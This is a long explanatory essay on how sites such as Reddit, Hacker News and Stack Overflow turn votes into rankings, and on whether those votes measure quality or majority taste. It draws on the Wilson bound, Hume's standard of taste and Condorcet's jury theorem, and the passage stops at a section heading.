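# Ranking by community votes: do the votes track quality or majority taste?

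## How does a site turn votes into a ranking?

On a site that ranks by community votes, members submit links, posts, comments or answers, and other members vote each one up or down. The site's software then sorts the page so that the items with the most support are near the top. Reddit, a large collection of topic forums (subreddits), works this way. So do the technology news page Hacker News (owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator), the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and many smaller forums. The method is attractive because nobody has to read everything. Voting moves some of the burden of sorting from the individual to the group (Mills 2009, *“Social News” web-sites with democratic interfaces*).

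A high score on such a site may mean that an item is good, that many people like it whatever its merits, or only that many people saw it. Readers can't tell which from the score alone. How far votes track quality, and how far they track the taste of the largest group of voters, depends first on how the site calculates its ranking from them.

### Votes, scores and karma

Users upvote items they favour and downvote items they don't. An item's score is usually its upvotes minus its downvotes, so 60 upvotes and 15 downvotes give a score of 45. Forums such as LessWrong call this score karma, and some of them count a high-karma member's vote as more than one point. On Reddit and Hacker News, karma is a member's approximate total across everything they have posted. Hacker News uses anti-abuse software that drops some votes, according to its FAQ. Reddit karma does not match upvotes one for one, according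 to Reddit help pages quoted by Android Authority.

Sites also differ in how they limit voting. Hacker News members can't downvote stories, and they can downvote comments only after their karma passes a threshold. According to Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), voters on that site lost some reputation for each downvote and could cast at most 30 votes a day. A Hacker News story's score therefore doesn't reflect how many people disliked it, while a score of 10 on Reddit could come from ten upvotes or from 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes.

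Stack Overflow listed answers by score, highest first. That suits a page whose contents stay useful for years. On a news page the same rule would keep last year's favourites on top, so news sites combine a post's score with its age.

### Reddit's "hot" order

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, a study of how closely popularity on Reddit and Hacker News follows quality, gives the formula by which subreddits ordered posts in 2014:

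hot = log10(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes) / 750

The base-10 logarithm turns 10 points into 1, 100 points into 2 and 1,000 points into 3. A post with 100 points that is 750 minutes (twelve and a half hours) old has a value of 2 − 1 = 1. A new post with 10 points has a value of 1 − 0 = 1, so the two tie. At 25 hours old, the first post would need 1,000 points to tie with a new post that has 10. The points needed increase tenfold every twelve and a half hours, so no post can keep up for long.

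Lemmy's *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, a design note for an open-source alternative to Reddit, gives a practical reason for the logarithm: votes tend to snowball, so the first ten should matter as much as the next hundred. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, arrived at almost the same formula from theory. He supposed that a reader gains one unit from a new story she likes, loses one from a new story she dislikes, and gets nothing from a story she has already seen. If readers come back at random moments, every S seconds on average, the chance that one of them has not yet seen a story t seconds old is e^(−t/S). With U upvotes and D downvotes, the expected gain from showing her the story is

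(U − D) / (U + D + 2) × e^(−t/S)

The 2 comes from adding one imaginary vote each way, which keeps a story with a single vote from looking like a sure thing. Taking logarithms, which leaves the order unchanged, gives

ln(U − D) − ln(U + D + 2) − t/S

In the same units, Reddit's formula is ln(U − D) − t/19,543. It would suit someone who visits every 19,543 seconds, or about 5.4 hours, if it included the middle term, which divides by the number of votes. Miller points out that without this term, an item with a great many votes ranks high even when a large share of them are negative.

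### Hacker News

The Hacker News formula divides where Reddit's subtracts:

rank value = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A story with 21 votes after one hour scores 20^0.8 / 3^1.8, which is 10.99 / 7.22, or about 1.52. A story with 101 votes after eight hours scores 100^0.8 / 10^1.8, which is 39.8 / 63.1, or about 0.63. The younger story ranks higher with about a fifth of the votes. Because the exponent on time is larger than the exponent on votes, a story's score eventually falls even if it keeps gaining votes at a steady rate. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (Shirriff, 2009) gives the example of a story that collects 100 votes an hour and still eventually falls behind a new one that collects 10.

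The designers chose the constants. An earlier version of the code, which Shirriff compared with this one, had no exponent on the votes and an exponent of 1.4 on the time. That formula gives the two stories above nearly equal scores, about 4.30 and 3.98.

Hacker News's published code also multiplies the score from votes and age by penalty factors. In *How Hacker News ranking really works*, Shirriff (2013) measured these penalties by recording the top 60 stories every minute for several days. Most stories ranked where the formula predicted. The rest consistently ranked lower, and he estimated that they made up about 20 per cent of the front page and 38 per cent of the second. A penalty factor of 0.4 has the same effect as counting each vote as about 0.3 of a vote. One penalty, meant to curb arguments, applied to stories with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. It dropped an article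 on Chromebooks from 5th place to 22nd when the article reached 40 comments. Stoddard, using data from the following year, judged that penalties mattered little in most cases. The two accounts are compatible because many of the factors Shirriff found were mild, between 0.8 and 0.9, though the severe ones were enough to decide which story held first place.

### The Wilson lower bound

For comments and product ratings, age matters less, and the difficulty is comparing an item that has many votes with one that has few. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, rejected the two obvious methods. Sorting by score (positive minus negative ratings) puts an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings (score 1,000, 55 per cent positive) above one with 600 and 400 (score 200, 60 per cent positive). Reddit's hot order shares this fault. If both items were posts of the same age, the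 55 per cent one would rank as though it were almost nine hours younger. Sorting by the percentage of positive ratings can instead favour items with few votes, because two positive ratings out of two beat 100 out of 101.

Miller's remedy was a formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. The idea is to treat the votes so far as a sample and to ask how low the true share of positive votes could plausibly be. If p is the observed share, n the number of votes and z a constant that sets the degree of caution (1.96 for a 95 per cent interval), then

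lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For an item with 80 upvotes out of 100 votes, the numerator is 0.8 + 0.019 − 0.081 = 0.738 and the denominator is 1.038, so the score is about 0.71. For 9 upvotes out of 10, the numerator is 0.9 + 0.192 − 0.267 = 0.825 and the denominator is 1.384, so the score is about 0.60. The first item ranks higher despite its lower percentage of upvotes because luck affects a percentage less when it is based on 100 votes than on 10. An item with one upvote and no downvotes scores only 0.21.

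Reddit adopted this method for its "best" order of comments in 2009. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, explained it in a guest post for Reddit that Stack Overflow reprinted. He noted that a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 and 20. The formula gives them 0.62 and 0.54, while upvotes minus downvotes would reverse the order, with scores of 9 and 20. Munroe added that mistakes tend to correct themselves, since a comment near the top quickly gathers more votes. The value of z sets how cautious the formula is. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) uses a z of about 1.28, which narrows the gap between 80 of 100 and 9 of 10 to 0.74 against 0.72.

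Stack Overflow decided against the change. It had far fewer votes per item than Reddit, and few of them were downvotes because users lose reputation when they downvote. Its staff also worried that readers would be confused to see a lower number above a higher one.

Miller noted that the bound estimates only the share of *voters* who like an item, and that people who find something mediocre often do not vote. Nine upvotes and one downvote give a score of 0.60 whether 20 people saw the comment or 20,000 did. He suggested that positive ratings per page view might work better.

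### The formulas in use today

Some sites still publish their ranking code. One is Lobsters, a small forum for computing links, whose ranking Raykar (2026) explains in *How the Lobsters front page works*. It orders stories much as Reddit does, but with a window of 22 hours instead of twelve and a half. An upvote on a comment counts as half an upvote on the story, but comments cannot contribute more than the story's own score, so a heated thread cannot lift a story that few people voted for. Some tags, such as "rant", lower a story's starting value. Authors who submit their own work get a bonus of 0.25. Raykar calls this tiny, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale it has the same effect as 78 per cent more points.

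Hacker News still divides points by a power of age. According to its undated FAQ, rank also depends on user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights for particular accounts or sites, and moderator action, so readers cannot derive it from votes and time alone.

Reddit has moved furthest from its old formula. Copies of the open-source code survive, and Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, used one to reconstruct the ranking values of posts in Reddit's politics forum. But the formula for r/popular, the feed that Reddit shows even to visitors without an account, is proprietary. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded that feed every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They think the formula probably combines recency, the rate of commenting and the score. They also found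 that recent comments helped a post stay on the feed and climb it, so people who come to argue with a post may be raising it. The home feed's "Best" order had relied on votes, age and the time a reader spent in each community. Reddit announced, as quoted in Social Media Today, that it would use machine learning to personalise the page, so two readers no longer see the same ranking.

### Exposure times approval

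One relation holds under all of these formulas. Call the number of people who saw an item and could have voted on it its exposure. Call the share of them who upvoted it, less the share who downvoted it, its approval rate. Then

score = exposure × approval rate

When a site scores posts by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, the score depends on how many people see a post as well as how much they like it. If 10,000 people see a post, and 3 per cent upvote it and 1 per cent downvote it, its score is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If 1,000 people see another post, and 16 per cent upvote it and 1 per cent downvote it, its score is 1,000 × 0.15 = 150. The first post has the higher score, although the second has 7.5 times the score per viewer.

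Exposure is hard to know. As Stoddard remarks, an outsider who sees five votes cannot tell whether 5 people or 500 looked at the article, and even the site's owners know only who loaded the page, not how far down anyone read. Reddit's hot formula has no term for exposure. *Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) treats the age divisor in Hacker News's formula as a rough estimate of how many people had the chance to vote. The estimate is very rough, since a story that spent eight hours in first place has the same divisor as one that spent eight hours on the third page.

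Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News*, the documentation of an alternative reader for that site, describes a way to adjust a story's votes for its position. Its developers logged the position and votes of every story each minute for months. They found that the story in first place collects on average 10.2 per cent of all upvotes on the site, the tenth 2.4 per cent and the fortieth 0.4 per cent. In a minute with 9 upvotes site-wide, an average story in first place should therefore get 0.918 of a vote. Adding up these expectations over a story's life gives its expected upvotes, and dividing its actual upvotes by that sum shows how much more or less readers liked it than the average story. The method probably understates the best stories, because stories reach first place partly by being well liked, so some of the 10.2 per cent reflects approval as well as position.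 To show why a correction matters, the developers cite a story that users submitted three times within two days. The first two submissions got 6 upvotes between them and the third got 437. Readers' opinion can hardly have changed that much in two days, so most of the difference must lie in how many people saw the story.

### How a vote feed differs from an election

Voting on Reddit and similar sites works differently from an election in several ways, although every Reddit account had the same voting power in 2009, and Mills called the site's voting system a "democratic interface".

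- Voters choose which items to judge. A ballot paper puts every candidate before every voter, whereas a Reddit visitor in 2009 saw 25 items on the first page and voted on any of them or none. Mills analysed 3,446,522 votes on links from March of that year, a month in which 5,664,590 internet addresses visited the site. That is less than one vote per visitor.
- Each item has a different electorate. Two posts with a score of 50 may not have had a single voter in common, and the people who open a post on tax law are not a sample of the people who open one about cats.
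- Voters see the running total before they vote.
- A vote alters what other people get to vote on. This, for Mills, is what separates these sites from online opinion polls: an upvote makes it more likely that others will see the item, and a downvote less likely. Early votes carry the most weight, and Raykar found that on Lobsters a few can put a story on the front page.
- Polling never closes. New candidates arrive every minute, and the same votes yield a different order an hour later.
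- There is no register of voters. One person can open several accounts, so the software has to guess which votes are genuine, and the Hacker News code that Shirriff read in 2009 left out upvotes from accounts it flagged as suspect.
- The people who run the count can change its rules during the voting. Shirriff noted that Hacker News's programmers could alter the ranking constants while the server was running, in which case the formula in force at a given moment might not exist in any file.

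## What could "quality" mean, if it is not popularity?

Someone who complains that a bad post has a high score is judging the post by some standard other than its score. That standard could be what the same public would prefer if it saw every item equally often, what experts think, what the community thinks years later, whether the item is correct, or what people well placed to judge it agree on. A ranking by votes can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

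### What the public would like at equal exposure

Stoddard defines an article's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of randomly chosen users and hid the current scores and comment counts from them. This ranks articles by what the public would prefer if every article got equal exposure. His example is "Gangnam Style", then the most watched video on YouTube. If a large population rated every music video uploaded in 2012, the song's quality would be its place in that poll, whatever its view count. Stoddard expects that it would beat most other widely watched videos, and that some little-known video might well beat it.

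Researchers have occasionally held such a poll. In the Music Lab experiment, which Stoddard used to check his method, visitors to a website could listen to and download songs by unknown artists. One group saw the songs in random order with no download counts, and the number of times that group downloaded a song served as the measure of its quality.

On this definition, the post with 150 points from 1,000 viewers is better than the one with 200 points from 10,000, as long as its approval rate would stay high with a wider audience. It might not, because a post halfway down a subreddit reaches only people who visit that subreddit, while one at the top may also appear on Reddit's front page, where different people see it. Stoddard's model assumes a single audience, so he discarded observations of articles that had probably reached the front page.

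Equal exposure removes position effects and herding, but not the effect of majority taste. Suppose two people explain on a question-and-answer site how an aeroplane's wing produces lift. One gives the familiar but wrong explanation that air has farther to go over the top and must speed up to rejoin the air below. The other gives a longer, correct account. If 20 per cent of readers upvote the wrong answer and 2 per cent downvote it, while 8 per cent upvote the correct one and 1 per cent downvote it, then after 10,000 views each the net scores are 1,800 and 700, and the wrong answer is better by Stoddard's definition. More views at the same rates would widen the gap.

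Stoddard found that scores rose with estimated quality, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. That is evidence that luck in placement does not badly distort the ranking, but not that votes track expert opinion, later opinion, correctness or good judgement. He calls his definition of quality one among several, and he left out discussion threads, such as one asking for the coolest thing to buy for under $25, because their quality depends on the replies. He chose the definition because the sites treat a higher score as better, other things being equal. It also has the advantage of needing no outside authority.

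### Experts, and the same community later

Journals accept or reject a submitted paper on the advice of one, two or three expert referees. The film site Rotten Tomatoes publishes separate scores from professional reviewers and the general audience. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, propose the same arrangement for academic papers. Anyone could review a paper, each small subfield would have 20 to 100 endorsed experts, and the site would report both averages. A wide gap could mean that a mob had pushed the score, or equally that outsiders had exposed group-think among the experts. The gap alone doesn't show who is wrong, which makes it hard to use expert opinion as the standard for judging votes.

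People also have to interpret what experts say. While LessWrong's developers were planning a new version of the site, members argued about fonts. Several repeated the old rule that text on screens should have no serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters. One member objected that specialists had dropped the rule, linked to their articles, and asked how much karma it would take to make the rule true. Another read the same articles and replied that the main one covered only very sharp screens, so it did not contradict the rule for ordinary ones. Both respected expertise but disagreed about what the experts had concluded.

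Quality could also mean the judgment a community reaches over time. Arvan and colleagues regard a journal's decision as a stand-in for a field's long-term assessment after publication. In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, put a paper online called "An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything". Physicists discussed it on blogs and in further papers and came to agree that it was flawed. A vote on the day it appeared would have measured something different from a vote after that discussion, even with the same voters.

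Defining quality as a "later verdict" doesn't specify when to take that verdict, and the wait can be long. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that he presented as a proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Other mathematicians objected, and the argument went on for years. In 2020 a journal accepted the papers despite the objections.

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that lasting appeal is a better test of quality in poetry than in science. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, whereas Aristotle, Epicurus and Descartes had each given way to a successor. A bad poet might be popular for a while through authority or prejudice, but Hume thought it would not last. His test misses many posts on a news site, because later readers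 can reconsider only what earlier readers noticed.

### Correct answers and good judges

Some items have an answer that anyone can check. For example, a few lines of code either produce the right output or don't. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The others laugh at them both until they empty the cask and find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

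Correctness is the firmest of the five standards because it can settle a dispute even when the majority is wrong. But it covers only part of quality. Arvan and colleagues point out that a flawless article on a trivial topic may deserve a low rating, while a timely and important article may deserve a high one despite mediocre execution.

Hume drew a further lesson from the cask. The two men would have had equally good palates if nobody had ever emptied it, and they would only have found it harder to prove. With a poem there is no cask to empty, so Hume fell back on the people doing the tasting. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", and he gives them five traits:

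- strong sense, which includes seeing how the parts of a work fit together and what the work is for, since history should instruct and oratory persuade;
- delicacy, the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture, as the wine tasters did;
- practice in the art concerned, and more than one reading of the work itself;
- comparison with other works, without which even a crude painting looks impressive;
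- freedom from prejudice, including any friendship or rivalry with the author.

Hume thought most people lack at least one of the qualities of a good judge. Stoddard's randomly chosen users differ from Hume's judges because they look once, then vote or move on. Hume warned of the "flutter or hurry of thought" in a first reading, and of showy work that pleases at first but soon becomes dull. His judges are not the same as experts either, since a professor reviewing a rival's book has practice but may lack impartiality.

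The standard is circular, and therefore empty, if people recognise good judges by their admiration for good works and good works by the admiration of good judges. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, to be argued with evidence. This reply works fairly well for practice and prejudice, because one can find out how much poetry a critic has read and whether she knows the poet. It works less well for delicacy, because the natural evidence is her success in judging works whose merits people have already settled.

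### Is there a single scale?

Hume conceded that even true judges will disagree without any of them being wrong. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and nobody can show that any of these preferences is mistaken. Hume still thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. His standard can therefore distinguish works that differ greatly in quality, but not works that are close.

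A sceptic can take this much further, even into science, where one might most expect a single scale. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He agreed that scientists share these criteria but argued that they don't settle which theory to choose, because each is imprecise and they often conflict.

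Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, whose explanations of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary earth. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it needed only one circle per planet to explain the planets' general motions, while Ptolemy's needed two. But computing a planet's position, which was what astronomers actually did, took about the same labour in both systems.

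Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the imprecision of the criteria is part of the conflict between them. An ambiguous criterion such as simplicity can be split into two clear ones, mathematical economy and ease of computation, which then have to be weighted against each other. Two scientists can agree on every criterion but weight them differently and choose different theories, without either being irrational.

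The same thing can happen with two forum posts. Post A might score 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, while post B scores 6 for accuracy and 8 for clarity. A reader who weights accuracy at 70 per cent and clarity at 30 rates A at 7.5 and B at 6.6. A reader who weights them at 40 and 60 rates A at 6.0 and B at 7.2. The two readers disagree about which post is better even though they agree on how accurate and clear each one is. They would agree on the better post if it were both more accurate and clearer, because it would then score higher under any weights.

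One reply to Kuhn is that the weights given to criteria such as accuracy and simplicity are not a matter of choice. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to Kuhn's calling these criteria "values", because two people can hold opposed values without either being wrong, and the word suggests that scientists pick their criteria as they please. If the criteria matter because they help us find true theories, then some weightings are worse than others at finding them. This argument is persuasive for theories about planets, but it doesn't help us compare Ovid with Horace.

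Arvan and colleagues answer the sceptic differently. They argue that anyone who relies on peer review already accepts two assumptions. "Competency" means that researchers do better than chance at picking out good articles or ranking them; otherwise a journal might as well publish at random. "Intersubjectivity" means that there is broad, if rough, agreement on what would make an article on a given topic better or worse. Without it, a reviewer's liking a paper would give nobody else a reason to read it. Anyone who has thought better of a paper because of where it appeared is committed to both. Arvan and colleagues' main argument, that many reviewers judge better than a few, depends on these assumptions.

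This argument does not fully answer the sceptic. It shows what must be true if peer review works, but someone who thinks journal prestige is mostly noise can accept the argument and reject both assumptions. A reviewer's approval can also be useful without any shared scale if the reviewer's tastes resemble mine. People use film recommendations from friends in this way.

In their formal version of the argument, Arvan and colleagues assume that each reviewer's score for an article is, on average, the same number q, with personal quirks scattering scores around q, and that the better article has the higher q. If 60 per cent of voters on the two posts above weight accuracy heavily and 40 per cent prefer clarity, the averages are 6.90 for A and 6.84 for B. If the proportions are reversed, they are 6.60 and 6.96. Each crowd has a definite q for each post, but q depends on who votes. It is reasonable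 to call q quality if voters differ only in quirks that cancel out, but if they have lasting differences in what they want, q is only that crowd's average taste. The assumption of a shared q is safer for referees in one discipline, who share years of training, than for a general forum.

*Crowd-sourced peer review*, a critique of the proposal, argues that it was made with too little thought about what peer review is for. Hume similarly remarked that one must know the purpose of a work to judge it, and the same is true of a vote.

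### The quarrel over karma

In the LessWrong discussion that produced the dispute about fonts, one member argued that karma does not measure quality. He said it only adds up the crowd's opinions, and that on subjects he knew something about, the comments that rose in the rankings were local folk wisdom. In his view, combining the votes of people who know nothing about a topic does not produce knowledge of it.

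Another member reported the opposite, that highly voted comments were consistently more insightful than low ones. On this view, votes do not decide quality, but many separate estimates can help to discover it. He also argued, without assuming a shared scale of quality, that if a forum is worth reading, its average member's judgement probably resembles one's own, so upvotes are a reason to expect to like a comment. The critic replied that the same would be true on a partisan subreddit whose members agree about everything. Vote counts there would be useful to members but could still be very far from the truth.

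The defender and the critic can both be right, because they had different standards in mind. The defender was describing something close to equal-exposure preference within a like-minded public, while the critic wanted correctness or the opinion of people who know the subject. Their real disagreement was over whether, on that forum, such preference is evidence of correctness or informed opinion. Some members thought it was, since the forum prized careful reasoning. The critic answered that every crowd believes this of itself. Another member pointed out that when a group forms around controversial ideas, its consensus on those ideas may match the truth, contradict it or be unrelated to it, and its members are badly placed to find out which.

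Voters' competence also varies by topic. In the forum's 2016 survey, as a member quoted it, about 41 per cent of respondents gave some branch of computing as their profession and 2.2 per cent gave medicine. The score counts an upvote on a programming tip the same as one on a remedy for back pain.

Nobody in the exchange had data, but one member's impression was specific enough to test. On Reddit, he saw little difference between highly and moderately upvoted comments, and only the poorly upvoted ones were reliably bad. If he was right, votes would be better at identifying the worst comments than the best ones.

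### A joke, a proof, medical advice and a policy argument

A joke exists to amuse, so its quality is almost entirely how much people prefer it when all jokes get equal exposure, as long as those people are the audience it was meant for. Whether people still repeat it later adds a little information, because some jokes depend on last week's news. A joke can't be checked for correctness, and when a professional comedian thinks little of one that makes everybody laugh, the objection is mostly that it is unoriginal.

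A proof must first be correct, and its popularity among people who cannot follow it is irrelevant. Experts are needed to check it, which is a lot of work when it runs to 500 pages. Experts can also judge whether a correct proof is important, as can later mathematicians, who will find out whether it leads to further results.

Medical advice has a correct answer too, but the reader usually can't check it. A patient who recovers after following a tip might have recovered anyway, and it takes a trial with many patients to tell. Expert judgement is the practical substitute, though it may need later revision; one participant in the LessWrong argument named nutrition as a field whose experts had not reliably been right. Equal-exposure preference works worst as a measure of quality here, because readers like simple, reassuring advice whether or not it works.

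A policy argument, such as a post in favour of rent control, involves several of these kinds of quality. Anyone can check whether the post quotes the rents correctly. Economists can assess its forecast of how many flats landlords will build, and the forecast can later be compared with what they do build. People may disagree about how to weigh present tenants against future ones without either side being wrong, as Hume's readers do about Ovid and Horace. Judges who can set aside their own stake in the outcome are best placed to decide whether the author has treated the other side fairly. An upvote may express any of these judgements, or only the voter's own interest as a tenant.

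## When would a majority pick out the better contribution?

Suppose readers vote on quality, and one of two contributions is better by some standard that doesn't depend on their votes. When thousands of readers vote, the majority can be almost certain to pick the better one, even if each reader is only slightly more likely than not to do so. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved this in 1785. His jury theorem is the strongest argument that votes identify quality, and most later work on it examines how often its premises are true.

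### Condorcet's theorem

A group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises about the voters:

- Competence: each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, and p is greater than one half.
- Independence: one voter's being right tells nothing about whether another is right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

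The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. Under these premises, each vote is like an independent toss of a coin that lands on the correct answer with probability p, which is greater than one half. As the number of votes grows, the chance that the share of correct votes differs from p by at least any fixed amount shrinks to zero. If the share differs from p by less than the gap between p and one half, more than half of the votes are correct, and the majority is right.

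To see why each enlargement helps, add two voters to a group of 2k + 1. They can change the outcome only if the vote was as close as possible, k + 1 against k. If the majority was wrong by one vote, two correct newcomers rescue it. If it was right by one vote, two mistaken newcomers spoil it. The probability of a rescue minus the probability of a spoiling is

C × [p(1 − p)]^(k+1) × (2p − 1)

where C is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 2k + 1. The sign depends only on 2p − 1, which is positive exactly when p is above one half. With p = 0.6, three voters are right 64.8 per cent of the time. Two more add 3 × 0.24² × 0.2, or about 3.5 percentage points, which makes 68.3 per cent for five.

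When voters are barely competent, a reliable majority requires many more of them. Arvan and colleagues consider voters who are each right with probability p = 0.51. With 100 voters, the likeliest result is 51 to 49 for the correct option, and two more mistakes would reverse it. The group chooses the wrong option with probability about 0.38 and ties with probability 0.08, so it is right only 54 per cent of the time. With 100,000 voters, the likeliest result is 51,000 to 49,000, and the majority is wrong in about one in 10 billion such votes.

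The same arithmetic works against voters who are right slightly less than half the time. At p = 0.49, 100 voters choose the wrong option 54 per cent of the time, and 100,000 choose it almost every time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, give a reason to think that such incompetence wouldn't last: voters who learned that they were usually wrong could reverse their votes and become competent. But they would first have to learn this, and a reader who upvotes the familiar but wrong explanation of how a wing produces lift gets no signal that he has made a mistake.

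Competence also varies from person to person, so a bigger group can be less accurate than a smaller one. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than in a committee with two people who are right 60 per cent of the time. The committee's majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, because the other two can outvote her. Matching her would take about forty independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

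### More than two options, and whole rankings

A feed contains far more than two items. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which each voter chooses one of several options and the option with the most votes wins. Voters no longer have to be right more than half the time. Each only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than to choose any particular wrong one. Suppose each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer to a question, and chances of 35 and 25 per cent of choosing each of two wrong answers. With 500 independent voters, the correct answer comes first about 90 per cent of the time, even though each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

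Ranking the options is a different problem from choosing one of them. Condorcet supposed that there is a true order, and that every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of putting any two options in the right order. Each agreement between a vote and a proposed order then makes that order p/(1 − p) times more likely relative to one without the agreement. The order most likely to be true is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgements across all voters and pairs. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that Condorcet had found the statistically correct rule for ranking under these assumptions. It is called the Kemeny ranking, after the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959.

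The best rule for ranking all the posts isn't always the best for finding the top one. Suppose three readers rank posts A, B, C in that order, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Proposed order | Agreements with the five readers' pairwise judgements |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11 |
| B, A, C | 10 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| A, C, B | 6 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| C, B, A | 4 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, whatever the value of p. A post's chance of being the best is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that put it first. If readers judge pairs correctly 70 per cent of the time, A has a 62 per cent chance of being the best and B has a 37 per cent chance. If they are right only 55 per cent of the time, B leads by 44 per cent to 40, because both orders with B on top fit the votes fairly well. B would also win under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below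 it. Young found more generally that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option than majority comparisons do.

So the right rule for turning many votes into one choice or ranking depends on how voters err. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005), the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that some familiar rules are the best way to recover the truth, each under its own pattern of independent errors, and that others are not the best under any such pattern. If voters confuse neighbours in the true order more often than distant items, for example, then finding the most likely order means giving the majority's preference between two items more weight the further apart that order places them. Feed designers don't know which kinds of mistake their readers make, and an up or down vote records neither a ranking nor a comparison.

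### Voters who share the same evidence

Independence is the premise most likely to fail, and it fails even among people who never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks many economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, without letting them talk to one another. The economists still read the same published figures and interpret them with the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most sensible economists will be wrong. They may also all think badly on a day when the weather gives people headaches. One economist's mistake is then a sign that something has misled the others too. Secret voting prevents people from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove causes that affect them all.

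Statisticians deal with this by holding the common causes fixed. Among economists with the same figures, theories and weather, whatever still makes them differ is private to each, so independence becomes plausible again. But competence then has to exceed one half for every set of common causes, including misleading ones, and it doesn't, because people who reason sensibly from a false cue will mostly be wrong. Competence is believable only as an average over many circumstances, while independence is believable only if those circumstances are fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between the premises.

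Suppose voters rely on a common cue, such as what most of them learned at school. In 80 per cent of cases the cue is sound and each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right. In the other 20 per cent it misleads them and the probability is 0.4. One voter is therefore right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 per cent of the time. A huge crowd is nearly always right when the cue is sound and nearly always wrong when it misleads, so the crowd's accuracy approaches 80 per cent but can't exceed it.

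| Voters | Majority right, if voters with competence 0.56 were independent | Majority right, with the common cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 11 | 66% | 65% |
| 101 | 89% | 79% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% | 80% |

A very weak dependence between voters is enough to produce this ceiling. If one voter is right, the chance that another is right rises only from 56 to 57 per cent. Someone studying pairs of voters would hardly notice the dependence, and someone studying juries of eleven might not either.

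Larger groups can also do worse than smaller ones. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy and half are hard. Each adviser has a 0.99 probability of being right on an easy problem and a 0.49 probability on a hard one, so a single adviser is right 74 per cent of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it is right about half the time.

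To rule this out, they replace Condorcet's premise with a weaker one. Competence may fall below one half on some problems, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The school-cue example satisfies this, since competence is 0.6 more often than it is 0.4. The advisers violate it, since their competence is 0.49 half the time and never 0.51. Under the weaker premise, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones. Their accuracy approaches the share of problems on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. This is the most defensible version of the claim that crowds are wise, and it favours a large electorate over a small one, but it does not guarantee that a large majority is right.

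Direct imitation lowers the ceiling further. In one model, each voter either copies an opinion leader, with some fixed probability, or judges alone and is right with probability p. A very large crowd is virtually certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one sixth at p = 0.6 and about 2 per cent at p = 0.51. Above that limit, too few of the other voters judge correctly to form a majority when the leader is wrong, so the crowd is only as reliable as the leader.

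The ceiling disappears if every new voter brings new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Even then, something about the patient's body could distort every test at once. Programmers who each run a piece of code on their own machines before voting come close to this case, but people who all read the same post do not, because each extra reader adds only another interpretation of the same words.

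Discussion seems to threaten Condorcet's original theorem, which assumes that votes are independent, because it makes voters more alike. The revised theorem assumes that votes are independent once their common causes are held fixed. An argument that voters have all read is one of those causes, so discussion doesn't violate this assumption. Discussion usually also makes voters more competent, because readers judge a post better after seeing a comment that points out an error in it. It makes them less competent when the most persuasive commenter is mistaken.

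### Reviewers in place of jurors

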